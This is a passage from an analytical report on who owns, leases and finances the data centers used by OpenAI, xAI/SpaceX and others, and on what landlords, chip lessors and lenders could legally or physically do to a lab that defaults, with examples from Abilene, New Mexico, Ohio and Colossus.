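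Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028. The site would have fewer chips than that, because newer chips do the work of several H100s. By Nvidia's headline speeds, a Blackwell GPU equals about two and a half H100s, so the site would have about twenty times the computing power of the cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that trained Astra. The projection is uncertain because it is for two years ahead and the site is only half built.

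The county is also an owner of the New Mexico site, mainly for tax purposes. In September 2025 it approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for the project. Under such bonds in New Mexico, the county normally takes legal title to the property and leases it back to the company, which then saves on property tax. The county doesn't run anything on the site, so somebody who looked up the title might find the county's name but would learn little about who could turn off the chips.

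### The sites that OpenAI leases itself

In January 2026, OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 gigawatts in Milam County, Texas, with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, without Oracle as an intermediary. OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed at the same time to invest $500 million in SB Energy, so OpenAI owns part of its landlord. Its minority stake probably doesn't let it veto an eviction, but in a dispute OpenAI would lose money as both tenant and shareholder, and SoftBank would lose money as both landlord and shareholder in OpenAI.

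The lease removes one intermediary between OpenAI and the building, but OpenAI still won't own the computers there if Epoch AI is right that SoftBank will.

SB Energy plans a 10-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio, with about ten times the capacity that SpaceX had running at Colossus in March 2026. The campus would be at the old Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, on land that the US Department of Energy has long owned. Deutscher (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was the tenant, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

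Nobody has built a data center of that size, and much work and spending remain after a lease is signed. Fifty of the 200-megawatt campuses that Van Nieuwerburgh priced would cost $130 billion for the part a landlord usually provides and $280 billion for the part a tenant or cloud provider usually provides. The buyer of the computers has not been publicly reported. If SoftBank or another company buys them and leases them to OpenAI, Pike County will have the same arrangement as Milam County on a much larger scale.

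OpenAI and its partners have named two more US sites, which fit the same pattern. Vantage is building the Port Washington, Wisconsin, site for Oracle, and the Lordstown, Ohio, site is a SoftBank project.

### Oracle's position in the middle

At its leased sites, Oracle is both the landlords' tenant and OpenAI's cloud provider, and the landlords and OpenAI each depend on Oracle to keep its promises to the other.

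This adds a risk for OpenAI, which could lose the site without breaking any contract. If Oracle stopped paying Crusoe, OpenAI might have to leave even if it had always paid Oracle on time. Crusoe's rights are against Oracle, and OpenAI has no lease that would let it stay in the building. A careful customer would ask for protection against this, and Oracle may have negotiated some, but the contracts are not public.

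Oracle's main risk is that its leases last longer than OpenAI's commitment. At the end of November 2025, Oracle reported $248 billion of leases that it had signed but that hadn't started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. If OpenAI left after that, Oracle would still owe ten or more years of rent and would need to find someone else to use the buildings.

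Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI. It reported $553 billion of signed future business at the end of February 2026, and OpenAI's $300 billion would be more than half of that. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, by comparison, is about 19 percent of the equivalent figure at AWS. Oracle could lock OpenAI out faster than anyone else at Abilene, but it would also lose the most by doing so. If it did so over a disagreement, it would put most of its expected growth at risk and still owe its landlords rent.

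As with Amazon and Anthropic, that changes if the customer stops paying. Oracle would then need the machines back quickly to rent them to someone else, so its ability to cut off OpenAI's access is a much more serious threat if OpenAI runs out of money than if it merely does something Oracle dislikes.

### Bringing your own hardware

Oracle has to borrow heavily to buy chips for OpenAI, and investors began to worry about its debt. Oracle responded by having customers pay for more of the equipment. When it reported its results in March 2026, it said that most of its newest large AI contracts would not require it to raise more money, because customers would either pay in advance for the GPUs that Oracle buys or buy the GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle, an arrangement known as "bring your own hardware".

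When a customer pays Oracle in advance, Oracle owns the chips and the customer has, in effect, lent it money. If Oracle went bankrupt, that customer might have to wait with other creditors. A customer that brings its own hardware owns the chips and could in principle move them to another building when the contract ends.

But a customer that brings its own chips still doesn't control them from day to day. The chips would be in a building that Oracle leases, on a network that Oracle runs, and Oracle's staff would decide who can log in. Oracle could lock out the owner as easily as it could lock out a renter. The owner would have the right to get its chips back afterwards and a much stronger position in court, because Oracle couldn't rent them to someone else in the meantime. Oracle would therefore also have one less reason to act against a customer that fell behind on its payments.

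There is no public sign so far that OpenAI owns any chips this way. Oracle didn't name the customers when it described the arrangement, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chip owner at both Abilene and New Mexico. OpenAI could be one of the customers for capacity that Oracle hasn't delivered yet. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed to deploy AMD GPUs and to develop its own chip with Broadcom, and chips it designed would be natural candidates for it to own. Until a published contract or filing shows that OpenAI owns the hardware, it is safer to assume that Oracle owns the chips OpenAI uses at these sites.

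### The layers side by side

In this table, F marks a claim from a company's securities filing. R marks a claim from press reports, analysts, official announcements or the companies' own publicity. Where two companies share a layer, the table lists both.

| Site | Land | Building | Power supply | Chips | Daily operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Phoenix Investors (R) | Phoenix Investors; xAI leases (R) | Grid, with SpaceX's generators and batteries (F) | SpaceX (F); some leased through Valor (R) | SpaceX (F) |
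| Colossus II, Memphis and Southaven | xAI affiliates (R) | xAI affiliates (R) | On-site gas plant (F); Solaris shares a power venture (F) | SpaceX (F); some leased through Valor (R) | SpaceX (F) |
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium (R) | Crusoe and Blue Owl funds; Oracle leases (R) | AEP Texas grid, Lancium's equipment, backup gas plant (R) | Oracle (R) | Crusoe for the building, Oracle for the computers (R) |
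| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage (R) | Vantage; Oracle leases (R) | On-site gas generators (R) | Oracle (R) | Vantage for the building, Oracle for the computers (R) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital (R) | Related Digital; Oracle leases (R) | DTE Energy, under contract with an Oracle subsidiary (R) | Oracle (R) | Oracle for the computers (R) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | County title under the bonds (R) | BorderPlex and Stack; Oracle leases (R) | On-site generation (R) | Oracle (R) | Oracle for the computers (R) |
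| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (R) | SB Energy; OpenAI leases (R) | Mostly SB Energy (R) | SoftBank (R) | SB Energy for the site; computers unclear |
| Pike County, Ohio | Former federal enrichment site (R) | SB Energy; OpenAI leases (R) | AEP Ohio grid and new gas plants (R) | Unknown | Unknown |

Every F in the table is at Colossus. SpaceX had to describe its computing business to investors because it was about to sell them shares. Oracle files accounts too, but it reports its leases as a single $248 billion total, which doesn't show what it owes at Abilene or New Mexico. Most of the developers are private companies that publish very little.

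There are also fewer independent owners than the list of names suggests. Blue Owl's funds have an interest in the buildings at Abilene and New Mexico. SoftBank owns the landlord at Milam and Pike counties, is to own the chips at Milam, and would gain an interest in Vantage through DigitalBridge. One investor's decision could therefore affect several sites, and if SoftBank used its leverage, it would be acting against OpenAI, in which it has invested tens of billions of dollars.

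### How much each lab owns, leases and rents

xAI comes closest to having its own data centers. It runs all of its main capacity itself, but the buildings are split. SpaceX's computers drew 0.3 gigawatts in 2024, when the old factory was the only site, and 1 gigawatt by March 2026. If the factory's share has stayed about the same, something like 30 percent of the capacity is in a building that xAI reportedly leases and 70 percent is in buildings it reportedly bought. This is a rough estimate, since xAI may have added chips to the factory or moved some out.

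Public documents don't allow the same breakdown for the chips. SpaceX says it owns the clusters, but press reports describe leases on some of the GPUs inside them. Both can be true if SpaceX is using "own" loosely, and the leased share could be large.

A lab also doesn't necessarily use all the machines it owns. The 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would draw around half a gigawatt, at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each. That is about half of what SpaceX had running in March, so perhaps half the capacity of the largest lab-owned clusters in the world serves another lab, which uses SpaceX as another cloud provider.

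OpenAI is almost the reverse case, since public sources don't show it owning any layer outright at any of the six Stargate sites. The closest it comes is its stake in SB Energy, which is a share in a company, not in a particular building. It instead has two kinds of contract, and the balance between them depends heavily on whether one counts plans or working machines.

OpenAI would hold about two-thirds of its planned Stargate capacity under its own leases. Those leases, in Milam and Pike counties, total 11.2 gigawatts. About 5.7 gigawatts would come through Oracle, with 1.2 at Abilene and another 4.5 that the two companies agreed on in July 2025. But Pike County accounts for 10 of the 11.2 gigawatts. Without it, the direct share falls to 1.2 gigawatts out of 6.9, or about 17 percent.

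OpenAI still relies on other companies for the machines it has running. It rents all of its Abilene capacity from Oracle, and until recently Abilene was a small part of its total computing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene in December 2025 was about a ninth of that, though the two may not have measured power in the same way. The rest came from Microsoft and other companies that own or run the machines.

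When people say OpenAI "has" a data center, it nearly always has a contract to use one. The same is true of Anthropic, whose own sites with Fluidstack are at an early stage.

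## What can a landlord do?

A landlord's strongest right against a lab is to end the lease and evict the lab. Oracle holds most of the leases behind the Stargate sites, and the parties have kept them private. More is known about the site in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI's own affiliates are the tenants. The landlord there, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, has had to describe the deal to investors because it wants to sell them shares.

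### The Ohio leases

OpenAI signed 17 separate leases with SB Energy in August 2026 for a total of about eight gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. The ten gigawatts usually quoted for the campus is the power supply, which also has to run the cooling. In a draft term sheet for a local tax deal, Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 buildings, so each lease seems to cover one building, with an average capacity of about 470 megawatts. That is more than twice the capacity running at Abilene at the end of 2025.

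SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), by the landlord's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. SB Energy's request for federal help with permits, *FAST 41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, places the buildings on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the old uranium enrichment plant, not on the federal site.

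SB Energy supplies the hall, power, cooling and racks, and its customers bring the servers and processors, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's November filing. The machines in Ohio will therefore belong to OpenAI or to whoever buys them on its behalf.

SB Energy amended its registration statement for the third time on November 19, 2026. Perera (2026), a newsletter writer who studied the exhibits, identifies the tenant of Building 1 as Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate. Another OpenAI company, OpenAI Global, guarantees the lease. A separate tenant company can keep one building's debts separate from the others'. If Vela ran out of money, SB Energy would have to turn to OpenAI Global. SB Energy tells investors that OpenAI is among the tenants whose guarantors lack an investment-grade credit rating.

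If Vela misses its rent, SB Energy must send it a default notice and give it time to pay, called a cure period. SB Energy must also copy the notice to Nvidia, which guarantees part of what OpenAI owes on nine of the buildings. Nvidia then gets its own cure period, and SB Energy has to accept a payment from Nvidia as if it had come from Vela. Nvidia could therefore keep OpenAI in the building even if SB Energy wanted it out. Outsiders can't tell how long this would take, because SB Energy blacked out both cure periods in the public copy. Nvidia hid even the tenant's name in the copy of its guarantee that it filed in August, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

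OpenAI can't miss a rent payment in Ohio for some time, because none is due yet. It pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, and Latitude Media (2026) expects nothing to open before 2028. OpenAI could have to find another guarantor sooner, since SiliconANGLE reports that it must do so if Nvidia decides not to guarantee the remaining buildings.

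The companies have publicised one limit on what goes into the buildings. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes Pike County as a site exclusively for Nvidia computers, so OpenAI would need to put the chip it is developing with Broadcom somewhere else. This does not limit what OpenAI uses the computers for. If a lease deals with that at all, it is normally in the permitted-use clause, which typically lets the tenant run a data center and requires it to obey the law. Under a clause like that, SB Energy would have grounds to act if OpenAI broke the law in the building, but not over a training run that was alarming yet lawful.

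Access clauses wouldn't help a worried landlord much either. They usually let the landlord in for repairs and emergencies, often with a tenant escort because the machines hold confidential data. Thousands of GPUs working in sync raise and lower their power draw together, so a landlord that runs the electrical equipment could probably detect a large training run, but it couldn't tell what the model was learning to do.

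### A landlord that depends on its tenant

SB Energy had no data center in operation when it amended its filing in November. Nearly all of its $177 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from its power business, mainly solar and batteries. But it puts its signed future business at $439 billion, $430 billion of it for data centers, according to Latitude Media. Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* reported that the company has told investors it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both tenant and shareholder.

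To earn that money, SB Energy first has to raise most of the construction cost. It expects to spend $173 billion on data centers over about six years, and at the end of September it had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash, according to Quartr. Lenders will want to see tenants' promises to pay. SB Energy's contracts cover 8.8 gigawatts, so an average Ohio building would cost it about $9 billion and bring in a little over $1.1 billion a year, assuming every lease runs 20 years at the same rate. Under the draft tax deal, SB Energy would also owe local public bodies in Pike County $120 million by September 2029, even if no building was running.

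SB Energy also gave OpenAI a large incentive to become a tenant. In January 2026 it issued OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on set terms. The Journal reported that they were worth $3.6 billion at the time. *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026) reports that they were worth about $5.5 billion by the end of June, 11 times the $500 million that OpenAI had invested in cash.

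The $5.5 billion figure is probably out of date, because OpenAI's warrants seem to have lost value since June. SB Energy lost $1.2 billion from revaluing its warrants in the first nine months of the year, less than the $1.9 billion that OpenAI's warrants alone gained in the first six.

SB Energy's prospectus says OpenAI got its warrants for becoming the anchor tenant in Milam County, Texas, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, and SB Energy will account for them as a discount on rent. The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* connects them with Ohio instead. OpenAI earns one batch when SB Energy prices its first public share sale, and others as the company's market value passes certain milestones. A public fight between the two companies could lower that value, so OpenAI has some reason to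 stay on good terms with its landlord. But the milestones that the Journal describes don't depend on OpenAI paying its rent.

SB Energy warns investors that its board may face conflicts of interest when it enforces its rights against a related-party tenant. According to Perera, all of its signed data center leases are with related parties. SoftBank's attitude matters most because it controls SB Energy, and it has little to gain from pushing OpenAI out. Outside shareholders might want the board to be tougher, since many of them would own shares in the landlord but not in the tenant. But few outsiders can press the board until SB Energy holds its share sale, which it put off in September and was considering delaying until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

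### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

A tenant can also use the contract against its landlord. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl unit developing Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle is leasing to supply OpenAI. A force majeure notice is a formal claim that events beyond the sender's control excuse or delay a duty.

Oracle complained about possible delays in getting power, but the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing it, according to a person familiar with the deal quoted in Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*. The campus is to run on fuel cells that need natural gas, and the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 after the state refused permits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

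If the claim succeeds, Oracle will start paying full rent later. During construction it pays a lower rent, which gives Blue Owl a 9 percent annual return on about $3 billion of equity. Once the campus is complete, the rent should rise enough to make that return about 11 percent, a difference of about $60 million a year. Despite the delay, Blue Owl would still collect the higher rent for the full number of years.

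The Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the delay could be three years if both sides agree that a force majeure event linked to the power supply has occurred. By the same calculation, that would postpone about $180 million of Blue Owl's returns.

Oracle would still owe most of what it promised, including the project's debt costs and other expenses in the meantime and rent for the whole term afterwards. Reuters' source said Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances. People briefed on the matter told Bloomberg that the notice didn't put the project's $18 billion construction loan into default.

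Both companies publicly played down the notice. Oracle said that Project Jupiter was still on schedule and that such notices are common in large developments and don't by themselves establish a delay. Blue Owl said the financial commitments hadn't changed and that the companies were "fully aligned". But in a separate analysis that day, Reuters quoted the person familiar with the notice as saying that the project was being delayed by a year. That is hard to reconcile with Oracle's account, unless Oracle had already revised its schedule. Oracle could also have sent the notice as a precaution, because many contracts penalise parties that make such claims too late.

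Blue Owl could contest the claim by arguing that Oracle can't be excused from a job it took on itself, but it showed no sign in its public statements of wanting to. Its funds have a stake in the Abilene buildings, which Oracle also rents, so a lawsuit in New Mexico could damage their relationship there too.

The notice was between Oracle and Blue Owl's company, but OpenAI would get its computers later if the project slipped. The notice also worried people working on other deals. A person close to SB Energy's financing told Reuters that it was affecting their discussions. Rajat Rana, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, told Reuters that data center contracts had changed enormously since January. The Ohio leases date from August, so they may divide the cost of a delay differently.

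### What an eviction would involve

Suppose Building 1 in Ohio is open and full of machines, Vela has stopped paying, and both cure periods have run out. SB Energy would end the lease and, if Vela refused to leave, ask a court to evict it. Ohio law requires only three days' notice before such a suit. A simple case may take weeks, but a tenant with billions of dollars at stake would probably fight it for much longer.

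A landlord may be able to act faster in Texas, where the Abilene and Milam County buildings are. State law lets a commercial landlord change the locks on a tenant that is behind on rent and withhold the new key until the tenant pays, unless the lease says otherwise. A tenant's bankruptcy can delay a landlord in any state. A tenant that files before the lease ends normally has up to seven months to decide whether to keep the lease, as long as it pays the rent that comes due in that time.

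If SB Energy won an eviction case, it would get its building back with someone else's computers still inside. An average Ohio building could hold about 3,600 racks of the kind Nvidia sells now, at 130 kilowatts each, and the equipment in them would cost around $13 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. SB Energy owns the racks, but it couldn't simply sell the servers or rent them out. If its staff damaged the servers while unplugging the coolant lines and moving them into storage, it could be liable for the loss. It couldn't let the hall to another tenant until the racks were empty.

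The machines would probably stay where they were while the parties negotiated. SB Energy might lock the hall and wait for OpenAI to pay, or look for a new tenant willing to take over both the building and the chips. Whoever owned the chips would have to agree to the second option.

A shutdown would cost the tenant more than the rent. If the chips last between three and seven years, $13 billion of equipment loses roughly $1.9 billion to $4.4 billion of its value each year, compared with rent of a little over $1.1 billion. A tenant with money would pay quickly. SB Energy would be most likely to need the threat of a shutdown when the tenant has run out of cash, but the threat would work much less well then.

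OpenAI would lose capacity but probably not the model it was training. Even a cure period of a few days would give its engineers time to copy the latest checkpoint to another site. After a lockout, they would want to get back in to wipe or remove the disks, which might hold copies of OpenAI's most valuable models.

As at Abilene, an occupant could also lose its site if another company defaulted. In New Mexico, *Form of Sub sublease Project Jupiter Series B* (2025), a template connected with the county's bonds, names Yucca Growth Infrastructure as lessor of the project site and Green Chile Ventures as one of the lessees. As the title suggests, there are several leases above the occupant, so a default on any of them might cause it to lose the site.

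### Owning a building and running it

A landlord that only owns the building has much less physical control than one that also operates it. The table below applies the four questions to the first Colossus building, which Phoenix Investors reportedly leases to xAI, and to an average building in Ohio. The Colossus answers are partly inferred because that lease is private.

| Question | Phoenix at Colossus: owns the building | SB Energy in Ohio: owns and operates it |
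|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right? | Missed rent or another serious breach of the lease | The same, but Nvidia gets a chance to pay first in nine buildings |
| How long does it take? | Probably weeks or months | Minutes to cut power or cooling, once the cure periods end |
| Can it act physically? | Hardly, because SpaceX runs the site and its power equipment | Yes, through the staff who run the building |
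| What would acting cost it? | The rent on an old factory | A little over $1.1 billion a year, and perhaps lenders' trust in the other buildings |

Phoenix can probably afford to evict its tenant, but it would have to do so slowly. It bought a disused factory, which it could let again, perhaps for more money if the improved power supply stayed. SB Energy could stop the computers almost at once, but it would lose the income that pays for the building.

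An operator normally promises to keep the power and cooling running, and often owes the tenant money when they fail, so being able to cut the power doesn't give it the right to. If SB Energy shut down Building 1 before the lease allowed it, SB Energy would be in breach, and OpenAI might be able to claim damages or leave. An operator that deliberately caused an outage like the one at Abilene would also have trouble finding its next tenant.

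If powered buildings are still scarce, SB Energy might replace OpenAI quickly and lose little rent. But when the Journal saw SB Energy's draft filing, the company was still looking for a customer for a 900-megawatt site in Scurry County, Texas. That site is only a rough guide, because SB Energy has yet to build it and a finished building should be easier to let. Nvidia's guarantee could also cover part of the loss in Ohio.

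A new owner might be quicker to evict OpenAI. Perera says SB Energy may sell an Ohio building along with its lease, though none of the filings reports a sale. A buyer that owned no shares in OpenAI and had to repay a loan from one building's rent would have less reason to be patient than SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary.

Tenants have begun to bargain over who can buy the buildings they lease. *Datacenter Lease Building 4* (2025), a contract between a unit of the developer Applied Digital and the cloud company CoreWeave, defines an "Acceptable Counterparty" in a way that rules out CoreWeave's competitors and their affiliates. Such a term would stop a rival from buying the building and becoming CoreWeave's landlord, but not an ordinary investor who was stricter about the rent.

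## What can lenders and the owners of leased chips do?

A landlord that evicts a lab gets the building back, but the computers inside belong to someone else. At Colossus, some of them belong to companies that exist only to own chips and that borrowed most of the money to buy them. If xAI stopped paying, these companies could claim the machines, and their lenders would have a say in whether they did.

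### How a chip lease works

Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm behind these leases, runs a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure that buys GPUs and rents them to AI companies. Apollo, a much larger investment firm, arranges the loans. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors, describes a deal from February 2026 that worked like this:

1. Apollo and Valor set up a special-purpose vehicle, VCI Asset Holdings 2.
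2. Investors led by Valor put in $1.9 billion of equity, and lenders led by Apollo added $3.5 billion at 7.375 percent interest.
3. The vehicle spent the $5.4 billion on GPUs, which it bought directly from the manufacturer.
4. It leased the GPUs to SpaceX for five years on triple-net terms.
5. The vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent by February 2031, about when the lease ends, and its equity investors keep the rest.

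The lenders have a first lien, so their claim on the vehicle's assets comes before everyone else's. SpaceX also guarantees the lease, so they can rely on its rocket and satellite income as well as on xAI.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, lists three leases with Valor, under which SpaceX's subsidiary will pay totals of $6.986 billion, $6.633 billion and $6.587 billion. Five years' interest on $3.5 billion comes to at most $1.3 billion, so a vehicle like the one above would owe its lenders no more than $4.8 billion in total. Even the smallest lease would cover that with $1.8 billion to spare. The lenders could therefore be repaid in full even if the chips were worthless by 2031, and Valor's investors bear most of the risk that the chips will lose their value quickly.

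### Which deals have closed

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was raising $20 billion through a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. The plan was for about $7.5 billion in equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and the rest in debt. The deals Apollo has announced since then are smaller.

Apollo (2026) announced the first deal on January 7. Its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing to help Valor buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia was among the main investors in the Valor fund. The February deal involved the same sums, so the two documents could describe one transaction.

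SpaceX's accounts suggest that there were two deals. They show that a subsidiary sold AI equipment and leased it back in November 2025, before the February vehicle's deal, and that SpaceX still owed about $4.5 billion on the November deal at the end of the year. SpaceX also paid Valor $885 million in 2025. Subtracting that from a $5.4 billion purchase leaves almost exactly $4.5 billion, so the January announcement was probably about the November deal.

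If so, the two deals raised $10.8 billion, a little over half of the reported plan. SpaceX does not give a price for the third purchase, but if it was the same size, the total would be $16.2 billion. The leases add up to $20.2 billion, but that is what SpaceX will pay over several years, including the cost of financing, while the $20 billion in the original plan was to be raised at the start. According to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo and xAI close to $3.4bn financing for AI chip capacity*, The Information reported that Apollo was close to making another loan for xAI's chips. That loan is probably one of the three deals, so adding it would count the same money twice.

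By the end of April 2026, less than six months after the November deal, SpaceX had paid Valor about $2.8 billion, nearly 14 percent of the total, and had $17.4 billion left to pay. The payments therefore seem to be larger at the start, which protects Valor because the chips are losing value over the same period.

The leased chips probably make up a large part of Colossus. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $5.4 billion buys the equipment for a site of about 190 megawatts, so three such purchases would equip about 580 megawatts. SpaceX was running 1 gigawatt in March 2026 and planned to add 0.4 gigawatts. Valor's vehicles may therefore own roughly two-fifths of the planned total, although SpaceX tells investors that "owning the compute infrastructure" removes external bottlenecks.

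SpaceX's balance sheet doesn't show this, because SpaceX kept the November equipment on its books and recorded the money as debt. Courts use a different test to decide whether a lease is really a loan, so a judge could disagree with the accountants.

### The lessor's seat on the board

Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder, is a SpaceX director, so he has an interest on both sides of the leases. SpaceX says that its dealings with Tesla under one set of agreements were on terms at least as good as an unrelated party would offer, but it doesn't say this about the Valor leases. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting analyst, pointed out the difference to Fortune (2026) in May and said that any rent above the market price could amount to a "disguised dividend" for an insider. SpaceX also doesn't say in its filing whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases.

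At its June share sale, SpaceX planned to adopt a policy of sending deals with directors to its audit committee. Gracias, Valor's founder, is not on that committee, but he was to join the one that oversees executive pay, including Musk's. Musk can remove him from the board, so Gracias has personal reasons to avoid a dispute with his tenant.

Valor also has a much larger financial interest in SpaceX's success than in the chips. Its funds held about 503 million SpaceX shares, 4 percent of the total, before the share sale. Those shares were worth around $70 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation at which SpaceX went public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak, but even half of $70 billion is many times the $1.9 billion of equity in the February vehicle. If Valor seized chips and damaged confidence in SpaceX, its funds could lose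 far more on the shares than they saved on the lease.

Apollo's lenders have no such reason to be patient. They have a claim on the vehicle and need only the rent, so they are more likely to insist on action if SpaceX falls behind on payments.

### What a lender can usually do

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to AI labs, made chip-backed loans common. It borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.6 billion in 2024 through subsidiaries that hold the chips and the customer contracts, and it published the loan agreements when it went public in 2025. Other chip-backed loans tend to follow the same pattern.

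In the loan covenants, the borrower promises to send the lender regular financial statements, insure the machines and keep enough income coming in to cover its debt payments. It also promises not to sell the chips or pledge them to anyone else. The lender can see from the statements if the borrower is about to break a covenant. Customers often pay into a bank account that the lender controls, and the borrower receives what remains after the loan payment.

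After a default, the lender can stop advancing money and raise the interest rate. It can also accelerate the loan, which means demanding the whole balance at once. A borrower in trouble usually can't pay that, so the lender can seize the collateral.

A lender can usually take over the borrowing company without shutting off its machines, because it tends to have a claim on the company's shares as well as on the equipment. It can then bring in a new operator and leave the customers' contracts in place. A lab renting the chips might notice only a new name on the invoice. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments would repay the loan, so the lenders would have a strong reason to keep OpenAI's machines running.

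In practice, lenders often forgive a breach. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that CoreWeave had broken the terms of a $7.6 billion loan led by Blackstone, partly by using money to expand abroad. The lenders waived the breaches, and CoreWeave kept its chips.

### What SpaceX's other lenders can do

For a few months, lenders had claims on xAI's assets. In June 2025 the company issued $3 billion of secured notes at 12.5 percent interest and took out two secured loans of $1 billion each. The subsidiaries that guaranteed this debt included the two that signed for power equipment at its data centers.

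SpaceX repaid all of it in March 2026 with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace soon. Based on the schedule in its filing, repaying the notes early cost a premium of about $190 million. The bridge loan is unsecured, which gives its lenders fewer rights than the old ones had. They have no chips to seize, so if SpaceX stopped paying, they would have to sue or try to force it into bankruptcy. The interest is lower because xAI borrowed on SpaceX's credit. The margin is between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points over a benchmark rate, compared with 7.25 points on one of the old xAI loans.

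The bridge loan's covenants restrict SpaceX from pledging assets to other lenders, borrowing heavily through subsidiaries, changing the nature of its business or selling Starlink, its satellite internet service. None of the covenants SpaceX describes restricts what xAI trains or requires safety measures. Loans usually require the borrower to obey the law, so a serious breach of an AI safety law might count as a default, but a lawful training run would not.

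One loan covenant could still slow xAI down. It requires SpaceX to keep its debt, minus 85 percent of its cash, below 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. At the end of March the ratio was roughly 2.6, based on $29.1 billion of debt, $15.9 billion of cash and about $6 billion of adjusted earnings over the previous year, though the loan may define earnings a little differently. SpaceX could have spent about $8 billion more of its cash before reaching the limit. Its spending on infrastructure and research rose to $18 billion in the quarter that Fortune covered in August, and without new money from shareholders, a quarter like that could have broken the covenant.

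The June share sale brought in that money. SpaceX has to use the proceeds to repay the bridge loan within six months of receiving them, and this covenant ends when the loan does.

SpaceX went into technical default when it bought xAI on February 2, 2026, because the purchase left its subsidiaries with more debt than its $1.5 billion credit line allowed. The banks waived the default on March 2 as part of a refinancing, and raised the credit line to $5 billion in May. SpaceX hadn't borrowed on the line in 2025, so the banks probably had little to demand back. They also wanted the business of a company about to sell shares, and they used the default to renegotiate the contract.

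### When taking the chips back makes sense

Suppose Marlow, the invented lab from earlier, also leases chips. It owes $4 billion of future rent and has started missing payments. Tern, the vehicle that owns the chips, could remove them from the building and sell them for $2 billion. If Tern expects to collect more than half of the rent, it does better by leaving the chips where they are. At 60 percent, for example, it would expect $2.4 billion from waiting, compared with $2 billion from taking the chips.

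This leaves out two things that matter. Tern owes money to its own lender, say $1.8 billion. And the chips keep losing value while everyone waits, so if Marlow collapses a year later they might fetch only $1 billion. Ignoring interest, and assuming that Marlow pays either everything or nothing, each side would get these amounts:

| Outcome | Total | Tern's lender | Tern's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
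| Tern takes the chips now | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Tern waits and Marlow pays in full | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Tern waits and Marlow pays nothing | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Nothing |

The lender can only lose by waiting, because it gets its $1.8 billion if Tern acts now and can never get more. Tern's owners would rather wait even if Marlow has only a 10 percent chance of recovering, since they would get almost nothing from a sale. For the two combined, waiting is better if the chance of recovery is above a third. Above that point, the owners could offer the lender a fee or a higher interest rate to wait, and both would be better off. This is one reason defaults often end in a waiver.

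SpaceX is far from Marlow's position. The three Valor leases cost about $340 million a month on average if they all run for five years, and Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Valor would need some sign that SpaceX as a whole was failing before seizing the chips made financial sense.

Collecting the chips would also be difficult, because SpaceX runs the site and could keep the lessor out until a court ordered it to allow access. The lessor would then have to remove about 1,500 racks, based on a 190-megawatt purchase at 130 kilowatts per rack. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and is connected to cooling pipes.

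A bankruptcy would slow repossession further, because the vehicle would normally need the court's permission to collect its chips. SpaceX would not have to resume rent on leased equipment for 60 days, and it could keep the lease if it made up the missed payments. If a judge decided that the lease was really a loan, SpaceX would count as the owner of the chips and the vehicle as a lender with collateral. Either way, xAI could probably keep training for months after it stopped paying.

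### The banks at Abilene and Project Jupiter

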